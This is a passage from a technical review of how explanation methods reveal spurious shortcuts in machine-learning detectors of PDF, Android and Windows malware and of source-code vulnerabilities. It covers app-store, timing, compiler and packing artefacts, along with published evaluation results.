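Here πₖ is the weight of a linear model, βₖ holds its coefficients and εₖ is a noise term. The constraint, called the fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so LEMNA tends to highlight whole sequences. For data without a meaningful order, such as the PDF properties, Guo and colleagues chose a large S, which loosens the constraint. LEMNA uses the coefficients of the linear model that fits best near the input as the attribution.

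On a PDF classifier that used the same 135 properties, LEMNA approximated the output with a typical error of 0.026, against 0.118 for LIME. Copying the five features that LEMNA ranked most important from one document into a document of the opposite class changed the classifier's label in 75% of cases. Features chosen by LIME did no better than randomly chosen ones.

Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to correct errors. For each misclassified document, they made several copies with the five most misleading features replaced by random values, added these copies to the training data and retrained the classifier. On 3,000 test documents, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. They seem to have measured the improvement on the same documents whose errors they corrected, so the benefit for new files is probably smaller.

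### Six criteria for explanations

Warnecke and colleagues call their main criterion *descriptive accuracy*. They remove the k features that an explanation ranks highest and look at the score that the network f now gives to its original class c:

$$\text{DA}_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

A low value is good because it means the explanation found features the network needed. The detector from the earlier worked example, with the score 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1ab, gives an app with both features a score of 1.0. Removing a (premium SMS messages) lowers the score to 0.3, while removing b (the third-party store) lowers it only to 0.6, so an explanation that ranks a first is more accurate than one that ranks b first. The criterion measures only whether the explanation matches what the network uses, so if a detector relies entirely on the store, an explanation that names the store is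 perfectly accurate.

*Sparsity* matters because an analyst can check only a few features. Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to the range from −1 to 1 and measure how many lie close to zero. With h as the normalised histogram of the attributions, the share within a distance r of zero is

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(z)\, dz$$

For one malicious app, LRP marked 14 instructions with a relevance above 0.2, while LEMNA marked 2,048.

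An explanation method is *complete* if it produces a usable explanation for every possible input. This differs from the completeness property of integrated gradients. A method is *stable* if repeated runs on the same input give the same top features, measured by the overlap |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k between the top k features of runs i and j. It is *efficient* if the analyst does not have to wait for the explanation. LEMNA failed this criterion on the largest app, where it took about an hour. A method is *robust* if an attacker cannot alter the input so that the explanation no longer matches the decision.

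### How the methods compared

The table gives averages over all four networks. The descriptive accuracy column shows the area under the curve as more features are removed.

| Method | Access | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | White-box | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
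| Gradients | White-box | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | Black-box | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME when an analyst can see only the classifier's outputs. The accuracy test removes features by setting them to zero, which is also the usual baseline for integrated gradients, so it may slightly favour that method. Warnecke and colleagues judged none of the methods robust, but they relied on published attacks rather than running their own, and they note that most of these attacks would need changes to work on program code.

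LIME, LEMNA and SHAP use random variants of the input, so their results change from run to run. Two runs of the same method shared on average less than half of their top ten features on every network. For DAMD, where the comparison covered the top 50, they shared at most 4%. If an analyst ran SHAP on an app classified by DAMD and found a suspicious instruction, the next run would probably not show it again.

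These results partly contradict those of Guo and colleagues, who found LIME no better than chance on almost the same PDF classifier. Warnecke and colleagues measured a descriptive accuracy of 0.257 for LIME and 0.405 for LEMNA on PDF documents, where lower is better. They wrote their own version of LEMNA and used three linear models where Guo and colleagues had used six, but it is not clear whether this explains the difference. Testing the methods on the detector in question seems safer than relying on a published ranking.

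The black-box methods also failed to explain many verdicts of "benign". To learn which features matter, they need some variants of the app that the detector assigns to the opposite class. Warnecke and colleagues found that 5% of the variants could be enough. Only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data reached this level (their appendix gives 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another), compared with 97% of the malicious ones. A few features make an app look malicious, so deleting features at random often makes malware look benign but rarely makes a benign app look malicious. For one benign app, SHAP assigned zero to every feature. This is a serious gap in a search for shortcuts, because a detector may well use a spurious feature as a sign that an app is harmless.

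### What the PDF detector had learned

The explanations for malicious PDF documents mostly highlighted JavaScript. In the dataset, 88% of the malicious documents contained it, compared with about 6% of the benign ones. Attackers use JavaScript to exploit PDF readers, so the feature is relevant to the task. But many harmless forms use it too, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could evade the detector by avoiding or disguising JavaScript.

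Half of the documents in this dataset are malicious. JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious documents and 6% of the benign ones, so a rule that flagged every document with JavaScript would have a precision of about 94%. If only 1% of documents were malicious, the same rule would produce 88 true alarms and 594 false ones per 10,000 documents, a precision of 13%. The detector also uses other features, but its near-perfect score on balanced data is weak evidence of how it would perform in an office where almost every attachment is harmless.

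Warnecke and colleagues considered some of the other features artefacts of the dataset, including the number of trailer sections, which are part of the normal structure of a PDF file, and the number of boxes in US letter size. The strongest signs of a benign document included fonts, which 98.4% of the benign documents and 20.8% of the malicious ones had, and a title (68.6% against 4.8%). Attackers who build a file only to deliver an exploit have little reason to add text or a title, but could easily do so.

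One of the top features for malware was the average position of the pages, which was present in every document of both classes. The detector uses only the presence or absence of each property, so this feature cannot separate the classes. It probably ranked high because of the all-zero baseline, which no real PDF resembles. Any property that raises the score relative to this empty input receives credit, even if all documents share it.

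### What the Android detectors had learned

For several benign apps, the explanations of Drebin+ highlighted three features: the app uses a touchscreen, appears in the phone's launcher and has permission to access the internet. All three are also common in malware. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that the combination is an artefact the network uses to recognise benign apps, though they add that it is hard to define what makes an app benign.

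The explanation method may also contribute to this result. An app is often benign because it lacks something, such as permission to send SMS messages. With an all-zero baseline, integrated gradients give an absent feature zero attribution because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. The attribution goes to features that are present, and the touchscreen and launcher icon features are present in almost every app. Retraining the network without the three features would have helped to show whether it relies on them, but Warnecke and colleagues did not report such a test.

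For malicious apps, the same network relied on features that made sense. Permission to send SMS messages scored consistently high, as did access to the phone's state and a call that reads the SIM card's country code. These features fit the FakeInstaller malware family, which was common at the time and secretly sends messages to premium numbers.

The results for DAMD were more impressive, because nobody had told this network which properties to look at. Warnecke and colleagues examined three malware families. In GoldDream, the most relevant instructions came from a function that intercepts incoming messages and phone calls and stores the information in files, which the malware later sends to an external server. In DroidKungFu and DroidDream, they came from code that exploits the phone or installs the malware permanently. Such explanations would show an analyst where to start reading the code.

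The highlighted sequence was identical in all members of a family, so although the network had learned a genuine part of the malicious behaviour, it may have learned only one group's implementation of it. From their description, Warnecke and colleagues did not keep families separate when they divided the apps into training and test data, so the results do not show whether the network would recognise the same behaviour in a family absent from the training data.

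### The app store experiment

An analyst can find a feature that looks suspicious by reading explanations, but researchers need data without the suspected correlation to show that the feature matters. Arp and colleagues used such data to examine the effect of the store an Android app comes from.

Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, which held more than 11 million apps from 18 sources at the time. About 80% of the apps in the collection come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese stores. Simple random sampling from AndroZoo therefore leads to the sampling bias described earlier.

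Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. The first also contained 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, while the second contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. On each dataset they trained a linear support vector machine, which is not a deep network, using the features of the Drebin detector. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

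| | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| Missed malware per 1,000 malicious apps | 36 | 154 |
| False alarms per 10,000 benign apps | about 32 | about 64 |

The detector missed more than four times as much malware on the second dataset, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. This is because accuracy counts all apps equally, and ten out of eleven are benign:

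$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1{,}000 \cdot \text{recall} + 10{,}000 \cdot \text{share of benign apps passed}}{11{,}000}$$

Only about one app in eleven was malware, so a fall in recall of 11.8 points lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points. Additional false alarms account for the rest of the drop in accuracy. A program that called every app benign would be 90.9% accurate without detecting any malware. With a second set of features, based on instruction sequences, recall fell from 0.883 to 0.734 and accuracy from 0.972 to 0.948.

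Recall may have fallen only because malware on Google Play has passed Google's own checks and is harder to detect. The model's weights are better evidence that the detector used the store. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app. It can appear in an app's code for harmless reasons, such as a link that asks users for a rating, and it mainly shows where the developer meant to sell the app.

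### Swapping the stores

In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on five detectors, some of them deep networks. They collected 15,000 benign and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from other sources. They trained each detector on benign apps from one group and malware from the other, then tested it with the sources swapped. The table shows the F1 scores.

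| Detector | Type of model | Both classes from Google Play | Classes from different stores | Stores swapped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Linear | 0.776 | 0.899 | 0.082 |
| DeepDrebin | Deep network | 0.788 | 0.904 | 0.067 |
| MalScan | Random forest | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.080 |
| RAMDA | Deep network | 0.524 | 0.844 | 0.061 |
| HCC | Neural encoder | 0.813 | 0.936 | 0.076 |

After the swap, all five detectors had lower F1 scores than a coin toss, which would score about 0.17 even if only one test app in ten were malicious. The detectors were therefore applying a rule about origin that now gave the wrong answer, rather than just missing a useful clue.

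RAMDA gained the most from the separated stores. MalScan did no better with them than on Google Play alone, yet it collapsed just as badly when the stores were swapped. A detector can therefore depend on the store even if its benchmark score is not suspiciously high.

The collapse also occurs because apps from different stores differ in many ways, so what a detector learns about malware in one store carries over poorly to another. When Chow and colleagues took both classes from Google Play for training and both from the other sources for testing, the F1 scores were between 0.23 and 0.30, even though the store could not have predicted the label during training. They recommend taking both classes from the same store and reporting results for each store separately. More than half of the 42 Android datasets they surveyed mixed their sources.

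### Apps from different years

An app's age can separate the classes in the same way. Researchers often reuse old malware collections and download current benign apps, so the malware is several years older. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, reproduced this with apps from 2010 to 2020. When both classes covered the whole period, the linear Drebin detector had an accuracy of 92.4%. With malware from 2010–2012 and benign apps from 2018–2020, accuracy rose to 99.3%, but the same model was only 14% accurate on new malware and old benign apps. A model trained on new malware and old benign apps fell from 99.1% to 9% when the periods were swapped.

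The explanations showed why. One important feature was a component of Google's advertising library that became available in 2013, so no app from 2010–2012 could contain it. The component was a strong sign of whichever class, benign or malware, had the newer apps. The deep networks that Liu and colleagues tested, including one with an attention mechanism, also had an accuracy above 98% when the malware was older.

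Another feature was a call that reads the phone's unique identifier. An analyst would accept this as a sign of spyware, and earlier publications had presented it as one. But Google deprecated the call in 2017, and it counted towards malware only when the malware was old. When the malware was new and the benign apps were old, it became a weak sign of a benign app. This is a reason for caution about the sensible-looking features that Warnecke and colleagues found, since such features may still get their weight from an artefact.

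Researchers have since developed stricter rules for such evaluations, including those in *TESSERACT* (2024), a framework for finding temporal and sampling biases in tests of malware detectors. According to Chow and colleagues, its rules require that the training apps be older than the test apps, that both classes cover the same period and that about 10% of the test apps be malicious. The rules do not control for which store the apps came from. Chow and colleagues compared two large datasets that follow the rules, and the detector HCC had an average F1 score over time of 0.91 on one and 0.72 on the other. In the dataset with the higher score, nearly all benign apps came from Google Play, while 82% of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. The datasets also differed in how they dated apps and how many antivirus engines had to flag an app as malware. When Chow and colleagues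 built a new dataset from Google Play alone, with apps from 2021 to 2023, none of the five detectors scored above 0.46. This dataset includes malware that only two engines flagged, which is harder to detect, so removing shortcuts does not fully explain the lower scores.

Even with clean data, a detector may prefer features that do not last. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, trained DeepDrebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps up to 2021. For each feature j they calculated the share r of apps that have it. They call a feature temporally invariant if this share stays close to its value in the training data S₀ and still differs between malicious (+) and benign (−) apps in every later period t:

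$$|r_j(S_t) - r_j(S_0)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |r_j(S_t^{+}) - r_j(S_t^{-})| \ge \delta$$

The ten features that best separated the classes in 2014 remained useful for years, but the detector's performance declined steadily. Integrated gradients indicated that it relied heavily on other features, whose usefulness fluctuated. The training data therefore contained the information needed for a more durable detector, but ordinary training had not made good use of it. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that regularly retrained detectors also tended to perform better when more features kept their association with the same class.

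*LAMDA* (2025) provides a larger dataset for such studies, with more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and SHAP attributions that show how feature importance shifts. Chow and colleagues object that it does not remove the biases they identified. For example, it dates apps by when AndroZoo collected them, which they found does not reliably indicate when an app appeared on Google Play.

Researchers also disagree about which features are genuine. Zheng and colleagues name GET_TASKS, a permission to see which other apps are running, as a feature that reflects lasting malicious intent. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of a deprecated feature that may be unrelated to malicious behaviour. Both views could be right, since the permission is useful to spyware and honest developers stopped requesting it after Google deprecated it in 2014. A feature can also be stable without being genuine.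 If benign apps keep linking to play.google.com and malware from other stores does not, the address will meet both of Zheng and colleagues' conditions as long as researchers keep collecting their apps in the same way.

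## Windows malware detectors that read raw bytes

Most of the Android and PDF detectors above use a list of properties that researchers chose in advance. Some Windows detectors instead read a program's file byte by byte, so training alone determines which patterns matter. Their developers don't have to write a parser for malicious files. Writing such a parser is error-prone because malware often breaks the rules of the file format. But the network's input also includes every trace that a compiler or other tool left in the file, even traces unrelated to what the program does.

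### The parts of a Windows program

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The table lists its parts roughly in the order in which they appear in a file.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A tiny program for MS-DOS, which tells the user that the file cannot run there |
| PE header | Information for loading the program, divided into a COFF header and an "optional" header, which every standalone program has |
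| Section table | The position, size and properties of each section |
| Sections | The program itself, with compiled code usually in `.text`, data in `.data` and icons and similar resources in `.rsrc` |
| Slack bytes | Unused space between the sections |
| Overlay | Anything that follows the last section, often a digital signature |

Microsoft keeps the DOS part only for compatibility. In the DOS header, Windows uses only the letters MZ at the start, which identify the file type, and a number that gives the position of the PE header. Slack bytes exist because compilers round up each section's size to a multiple of a fixed unit. If the unit is 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of code takes up 1,536 bytes, and the last 236 are slack.

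### How MalConv turns bytes into a verdict

Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced MalConv, the best-known network of this kind, in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. MalConv reads up to about two million bytes and pads shorter files with a value that no real byte can have. An embedding layer then replaces each byte with eight numbers learned in training. The raw values would be misleading because byte 65 is not meaningfully more similar to byte 66 than to byte 200.

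Next, the network divides the sequence into windows of 500 bytes, and each of 128 filters gives every window a score. For filter k and window t, with the embedded bytes z,

$$a_{k,t} = (u_k \cdot z_t + b_k)\,\sigma(v_k \cdot z_t + c_k), \qquad m_k = \max_t a_{k,t}$$

The model learns the weights u and v and the constants b and c during training. The function σ gives a value between 0 and 1, so the second factor works as a gate that controls how much of the first passes through. Only the highest score of each filter, mₖ, reaches the final layers, which convert the 128 maxima into a probability that the file is malicious.

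At most 128 × 500 = 64,000 bytes therefore determine the classification, about 3% of a file that fills the whole input. The maximum records how well a pattern matched but not where. Raff and colleagues wanted the model to ignore location because the parts of a PE file can appear in almost any order. It also means a pattern in leftover bytes can count as much as one in a malicious function.

MalConv was trained on 400,000 files from an antivirus company. Its training set excluded the usual public data, in which the benign files come from a fresh Windows installation, because earlier models trained on such files had learned to recognise whether a file came from Microsoft instead of whether it was benign. MalConv's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on malicious and on benign files, was 89.6% on new files from the company and 88.1% on public ones.

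Raff and colleagues also checked where the winning windows were in 224 files. The PE header contained 61% of the windows that pointed to malware and 58% of those that pointed to a benign file, while the `.text` section contained 11% to 13%. The researchers regarded this as progress because older models based on short byte sequences had taken almost all their information from the header.

Researchers are still developing detectors that read raw bytes, and some now use transformers, as in *Bytes to Threats* (2026). The explanation studies below cover MalConv and a deeper convolutional network.

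### Two views of the header

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads one megabyte. They used an empty file, which consists only of padding, as the baseline. They rejected a file of zeros because the network gave it a 20% probability of being malware.

In the attributions they present for one malicious file, many bytes of the DOS header contribute to the result, some towards a malware verdict and others towards a benign one. The COFF and optional headers received more weight than any other part of the file. The code section also received a large share, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from code. They then showed that changing only the DOS header was enough to evade the detector with 52 of 60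 malicious files.

The attack proves that MalConv responds to unusual values in the DOS header, but not that it relies on them when classifying ordinary files. Demetrio and colleagues point out that most of these bytes are the same in every Windows program, so they cannot distinguish malware from benign programs. The empty baseline may explain part of the attribution these bytes receive, as it probably did for the page position in the PDF detector.

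*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion. Coull and Gardner, working at the security company FireEye, trained a network with five convolutional layers on the first 100 kilobytes of each file. They used up to 15.6 million files for training and 16.6 million newer ones for testing. To explain the network's verdicts on six ransomware files, they combined integrated gradients with SHAP and used 4,000 real files as the comparison. This method gives almost no credit to bytes that are identical in all files, so the two studies might have disagreed even if they had examined the same network.

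The features with the largest effects were ones that malware analysts also use:

- a checksum of zero in the header
- the absence of a digital signature
- the names of Windows functions that the program imports
- the Rich header, a block of data that only Microsoft's linker adds

The contents of the Rich header are scrambled, so Coull and Gardner think the network recognised only its presence. The header would suggest a benign file because a fair amount of malware is built with tools that don't add it, such as Delphi. First-layer filters also responded to instruction sequences, but those sequences did not appear among the features that mattered for the final score.

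Coull and Gardner call the learned features meaningful and attribute them to the network's depth and the amount of data. However, a feature that analysts recognise can still be spurious. Coull and Gardner acknowledge that a zero checksum is harmless, and the Rich header identifies the developer's tools. A harmless program built with Delphi would lack that header, and so lose evidence that it is benign, for a reason unrelated to its behaviour.

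### Measuring attribution by region

Together, these studies explained only a handful of files. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem using 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 210 benign files from the Windows 11 system folder. They examined MalConv and BBDNN, a network with Coull and Gardner's design. Both had been trained on EMBER, a public benchmark of Windows files, so BBDNN lacked the much larger training data that Coull and Gardner considered important.

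For each file, Perasso and colleagues computed integrated gradients with an empty baseline and 50 steps. They then selected the attributions in one region R, such as the slack bytes, and calculated their share of the total, averaged over the set of files X:

$$r_R = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \frac{\lVert IG_R(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert IG(x) \rVert^2}$$

The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared attributions. The last column of the table shows the remainder for all other regions, including the PE header.

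| Network | Files | Code section | Slack bytes | DOS header | Overlay | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.16 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.33 |
| BBDNN | Benign | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.31 |

The code section ranks first in every row, and the DOS header plays a much smaller part than the earlier debate suggested. The slack bytes are more worrying. Perasso and colleagues subtract the shares of the DOS header, slack and overlay from the share of the code, so a positive score means that the code outweighs the three regions they consider irrelevant. The overall scores are 0.29 for MalConv and 0.25 for BBDNN, but BBDNN scores about 0.41 on malicious files and only 0.05 on benign ones.

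Squaring makes these shares hard to interpret. If one byte has an attribution of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the single byte contributes as much to the score as the other fifty combined. After squaring, it has 98% of the total. Squaring also removes the sign, so the table does not show whether slack bytes pushed a verdict towards malware or away from it.

Perasso and colleagues also did not correct for the size of the regions, so a large code section may rank first in the table partly because it is large. If a benign file had 500,000 bytes of code and 5,000 slack bytes, MalConv's shares of 0.54 for code and 0.26 for slack would give each slack byte about 48 times the share of a code byte.

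The zeros for the overlay are weak evidence that the networks ignore it, because the overlay comes last in a file and truncation removes it first. BBDNN reads only the first 100 kilobytes, and 283 of the 420 files were longer. MalConv's limit is one megabyte, which 100 files exceeded. The other 320 files fit within that limit, but Perasso and colleagues do not say how many of them had an overlay.

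The label "code" is also imprecise for some of the malware. Where a file had no section named `.text`, Perasso and colleagues used the first section marked as executable, and in a compressed program that section may contain no readable malicious code. The benign files all came from one company's operating system, so their slack may not be typical.

The baseline may also inflate the share of the slack bytes, which are often zeros. In Demetrio and colleagues' version of MalConv, a file containing only zeros scored 20%, while an empty file scored almost 0%. By completeness, integrated gradients must distribute this difference among the zeros. Replacing the slack bytes and measuring the change in the verdict would have helped settle this, but Perasso and colleagues did not do so.

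### Withholding a compiler

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested MalConv's dependence on developers' tools more directly. On 184,103 PE files, MalConv reached an AUC of 0.999993. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Even counts of each byte value were enough to reach an AUC of 0.990.

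Canale then removed all benign files built with Microsoft's Visual C++ tools from the training data and put them in the test set. These included parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell. MalConv's AUC fell to 0.958, which is still fairly high, but 18% of these benign files scored above 0.999. At a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 1%, the detector found no malware. A later version of MalConv that reads whole files did no better, with an AUC of 0.947, so truncation was not the cause.

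LightGBM, the decision-tree ensemble, kept an AUC of 0.9996 in the same test. It used structural features, such as header fields, and statistics about the bytes. Whether a detector uses the code section or the header therefore doesn't determine whether it is reliable. MalConv failed because the patterns it learned for benign files were tied to the compilers in its training data, and an attribution map might not have revealed this.

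### What packing does to a detector

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the program when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide code from analysts, and software companies use them to save space, prevent copying or protect trade secrets. A detector that reads the file without running it has access to the unpacking routine, the compressed or encrypted contents and whatever the packer left unchanged.

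Packed sections look almost random. A common measure is Shannon entropy, calculated from the share p of each of the 256 byte values:

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Byte entropy has a maximum of 8 bits, reached when all byte values are equally common. *ViPER* (2026), which introduces a detector that estimates packing separately, cites early research that found values above 7 in packed sections. It also notes that archives, installers and media files fall in the same range, so high entropy does not prove that a program is packed.

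*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough experiments on packing. Its main results are for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, with more than 56,000 features, but MalConv behaved similarly. When first trained on packed malware and unpacked benign programs, the classifier raised false alarms on 2.6% of new unpacked benign files and 23.4% of packed ones.

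In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used one group of packers only on benign training files and the rest only on malware. When they swapped the groups in the test set, accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on the packers. The classifier had learned to recognise packers, much as the Android detectors had learned to recognise app stores.

With nine packers spread evenly over both classes, raising the share of packed files among the benign training examples from zero to 100% cut the false alarm rate on packed files from 99.8% to 16.0%. Packing evidently preserves some information useful for classification, but that information need not concern behaviour. One important clue was the header of compressed archives stored among a program's resources, which was more common in benign software. The improvement did not always carry over to packers absent from the training data.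 When Aghakhani and colleagues left out the packer kkrunchy, the classifier flagged 83% of the benign files packed with it as malicious.

Commercial products had the same problem. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to VirusTotal and looked at six engines that used machine learning on static features. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed benign programs, depending on the engine and the packer. Researchers who use such verdicts as labels will mislabel packed benign files as malware, and a new detector trained on those labels will learn the same mistake.

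*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports almost no correlation (0.015) between how often a malware family is packed and how accurately a static classifier detects it. This seems to contradict the results above, but a detector that treats packing as a sign of malware would also detect packed families well. Its mistakes would be false alarms on packed benign software, which this comparison does not measure.

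### Changing the mix of packed files

*Beyond the Wrapper* used data from Aghakhani and colleagues to test which features classifiers rely on instead when packing becomes less informative. It tested TabNet, a deep network for tabular data, and XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, neither of which read raw bytes. Each experiment used 4,396 packed malicious files and 4,396 benign files, and only the share of benign files that were packed varied. The table shows which features ranked first in the surrogate trees for TabNet over five runs.

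| Benign files that were packed | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| 0% | The byte sequence QQSV in four of five runs |
| 20% | Mainly byte patterns from digital certificates |
| 40% | Certificate patterns in all five runs |
| 60% | Certificate patterns, with fragments of text also ranking high |
| 80% | Certificate patterns in four runs, part of a web address in the fifth |
| 100% | Certificate patterns and fragments of text |

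The letters QQSV are machine instructions displayed as text. These instructions save values before a function starts, and Microsoft's compiler often produces them in this order. The sequence occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files but in fewer than 400 of the packed malicious ones, where compression or encryption had usually destroyed it. It therefore indicated both the compiler and the absence of packing.

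Once some benign files were packed too, the classifier could no longer rely on this difference. It used another artefact, certificates, instead and still did not rely mainly on instructions. With 80% of benign files packed, typical certificate patterns occurred in about two thirds of the packed benign files and about 5% of the malware.

None of the mixes contains unpacked malware, so the experiments could not show whether the classifier would miss it. Aghakhani and colleagues had discarded the malware they labelled as unpacked because their own experiments did not need it. They checked 20 of those files by hand and found that 18 were packed. *Beyond the Wrapper* also does not report how closely its surrogate trees imitate the classifiers. For the first mix, the importance values listed for XGBoost are identical to TabNet's to three decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

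In another test on EMBER, the surrogate tree assigned all the importance to one feature in the first run and to a different one in the second. *Beyond the Wrapper* concludes that the classifier relied on a single strong feature. But the classifier might have used many features that carry similar information, while each small tree needed only one of them.

Certificates also show that analysts can disagree about which features are spurious. *Beyond the Wrapper* counts them as artefacts, whereas Coull and Gardner considered a missing signature a sensible feature for a network to learn. A valid signature gives some evidence of who published a program, but a byte pattern shows only that the file contains something like a certificate, not that the signature is valid. Aghakhani and colleagues also mention malware, such as Stuxnet, that carried valid signatures. A product could check the signature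 separately and leave the byte pattern out of its classifier.

### Is packing evidence of malice?

Packing differs from an app store or a recording date because the correlation is not just an accident of data collection. Malware authors have a reason to hide their code. How much this tells a detector depends on how often honest developers do the same:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{packed})}{P(\text{benign} \mid \text{packed})} = \frac{P(\text{packed} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{packed} \mid \text{benign})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

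Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign programs that a security company collected from its customers. With the 50% figure, packing multiplies the odds that a program is malicious by 1.5, which would raise a 1% probability to about 1.5%. An earlier study they cite found packing in 58% of malicious and 54% of benign web downloads, which would make it very weak evidence of malice. In a benchmark where all of the malware and none of the benign software is packed, packing separates the classes perfectly.

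Packing is spurious under the definition used here for a detector of malicious behaviour, because it is not part of what malware does to its victim. It can still be a reasonable feature for deciding which files to examine first, provided its weight reflects how common packing is in ordinary software. It would be a poor reason for a product to delete a file automatically, even if packing does correlate with malware, because the developer may have packed the program only to protect a licence.

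Removing the features that reveal packing does not solve the problem, because packing also hides the evidence a detector should use instead. Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted whole programs to test what a classifier could still learn. After they removed file size and entropy and repeated the feature selection, its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. An analyst can judge such a program by its behaviour only by running it in an isolated environment, where it unpacks itself, but some malware detects these environments and behaves harmlessly in them.

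## Source code classifiers for vulnerabilities and authorship

Some classifiers read source code, the text a programmer writes before a compiler turns it into machine instructions, so packing does not hinder them. Researchers have trained these classifiers to find vulnerabilities, which are programming errors an attacker can exploit, and to identify a program's author. In both tasks, classifiers can score well on some benchmarks by using features that have little to do with vulnerability or authorship.

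### A buffer overflow before and after preprocessing

A buffer is a block of memory with a fixed size. If a program writes more data to a buffer than it can hold, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to take over the program. Here is a short example in C:

```
char small[50];
char large[100];
memset(large, 'C', 100);
memmove(small, large, 100);
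```

The last line copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. A reader has to compare the numbers in the first and last lines to notice the error. If the first line reserved 200 characters, the code would be safe.

*VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) presented the first deep network for finding such errors. For each call to a library function such as `memmove`, the system collects the lines that affect the call's arguments or depend on them, including lines in other functions. It gives variables and functions generic names and divides the text into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets. A recurrent network then reads exactly 50 tokens, both forwards and backwards. If a snippet that leads up to the call is longer, the system cuts off its beginning.

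The dataset had 61,638 snippets with 6.17 million tokens, or about 100 per snippet, so the limit discarded at least half of all tokens. The line that sets a buffer's size usually comes early, so it is among the first to be discarded.

When Arp and colleagues and Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt the system, they also replaced numbers with placeholders, a step that Li and colleagues do not mention in their account of the renaming. In a similar example from Warnecke and colleagues, the sizes 50 and 100 both become INT0. The code above would turn into this:

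```
char VAR0[INT0];
char VAR1[INT0];
memset(VAR1, STR0, INT0);
memmove(VAR0, VAR1, INT0);
```

The safe version with 200 characters produces the same text, so any classifier will be wrong about one of the two. If a share p of the snippets with the same processed text are vulnerable, no classifier can have an error rate below min(p, 1 − p) on them. Li and colleagues removed some of these cases by deleting identical snippets with conflicting labels from their data.

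On buffer errors, VulDeePecker found 82.0% of the vulnerable snippets and raised false alarms on 2.9% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 86.6%. But 8,122 of the 8,642 programs came from SARD, a US government collection that includes artificial test cases. In an experiment limited to selected library functions, the false alarm rate was 3.4% on SARD and 22.9% on code from real products. Li and colleagues suspect that the network had too few real examples, but a network that had learned the conventions of the test cases would show the same gap.

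### Buffer sizes, brackets and a linear model

Arp and colleagues examined the 39,757 snippets for buffer errors, 26% of which were labeled "vulnerable". While classifying a sample by hand, they noticed that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted those sizes in the whole dataset.

| Buffer size | Times in safe code | Times in vulnerable code | Share in safe code |
|---|---|---|---|
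| 32 | 115 | 1 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 96 | 4 | 96% |
| 128 | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 53 | 17 | 76% |
| 100 | 4,315 | 2,049 | 68% |

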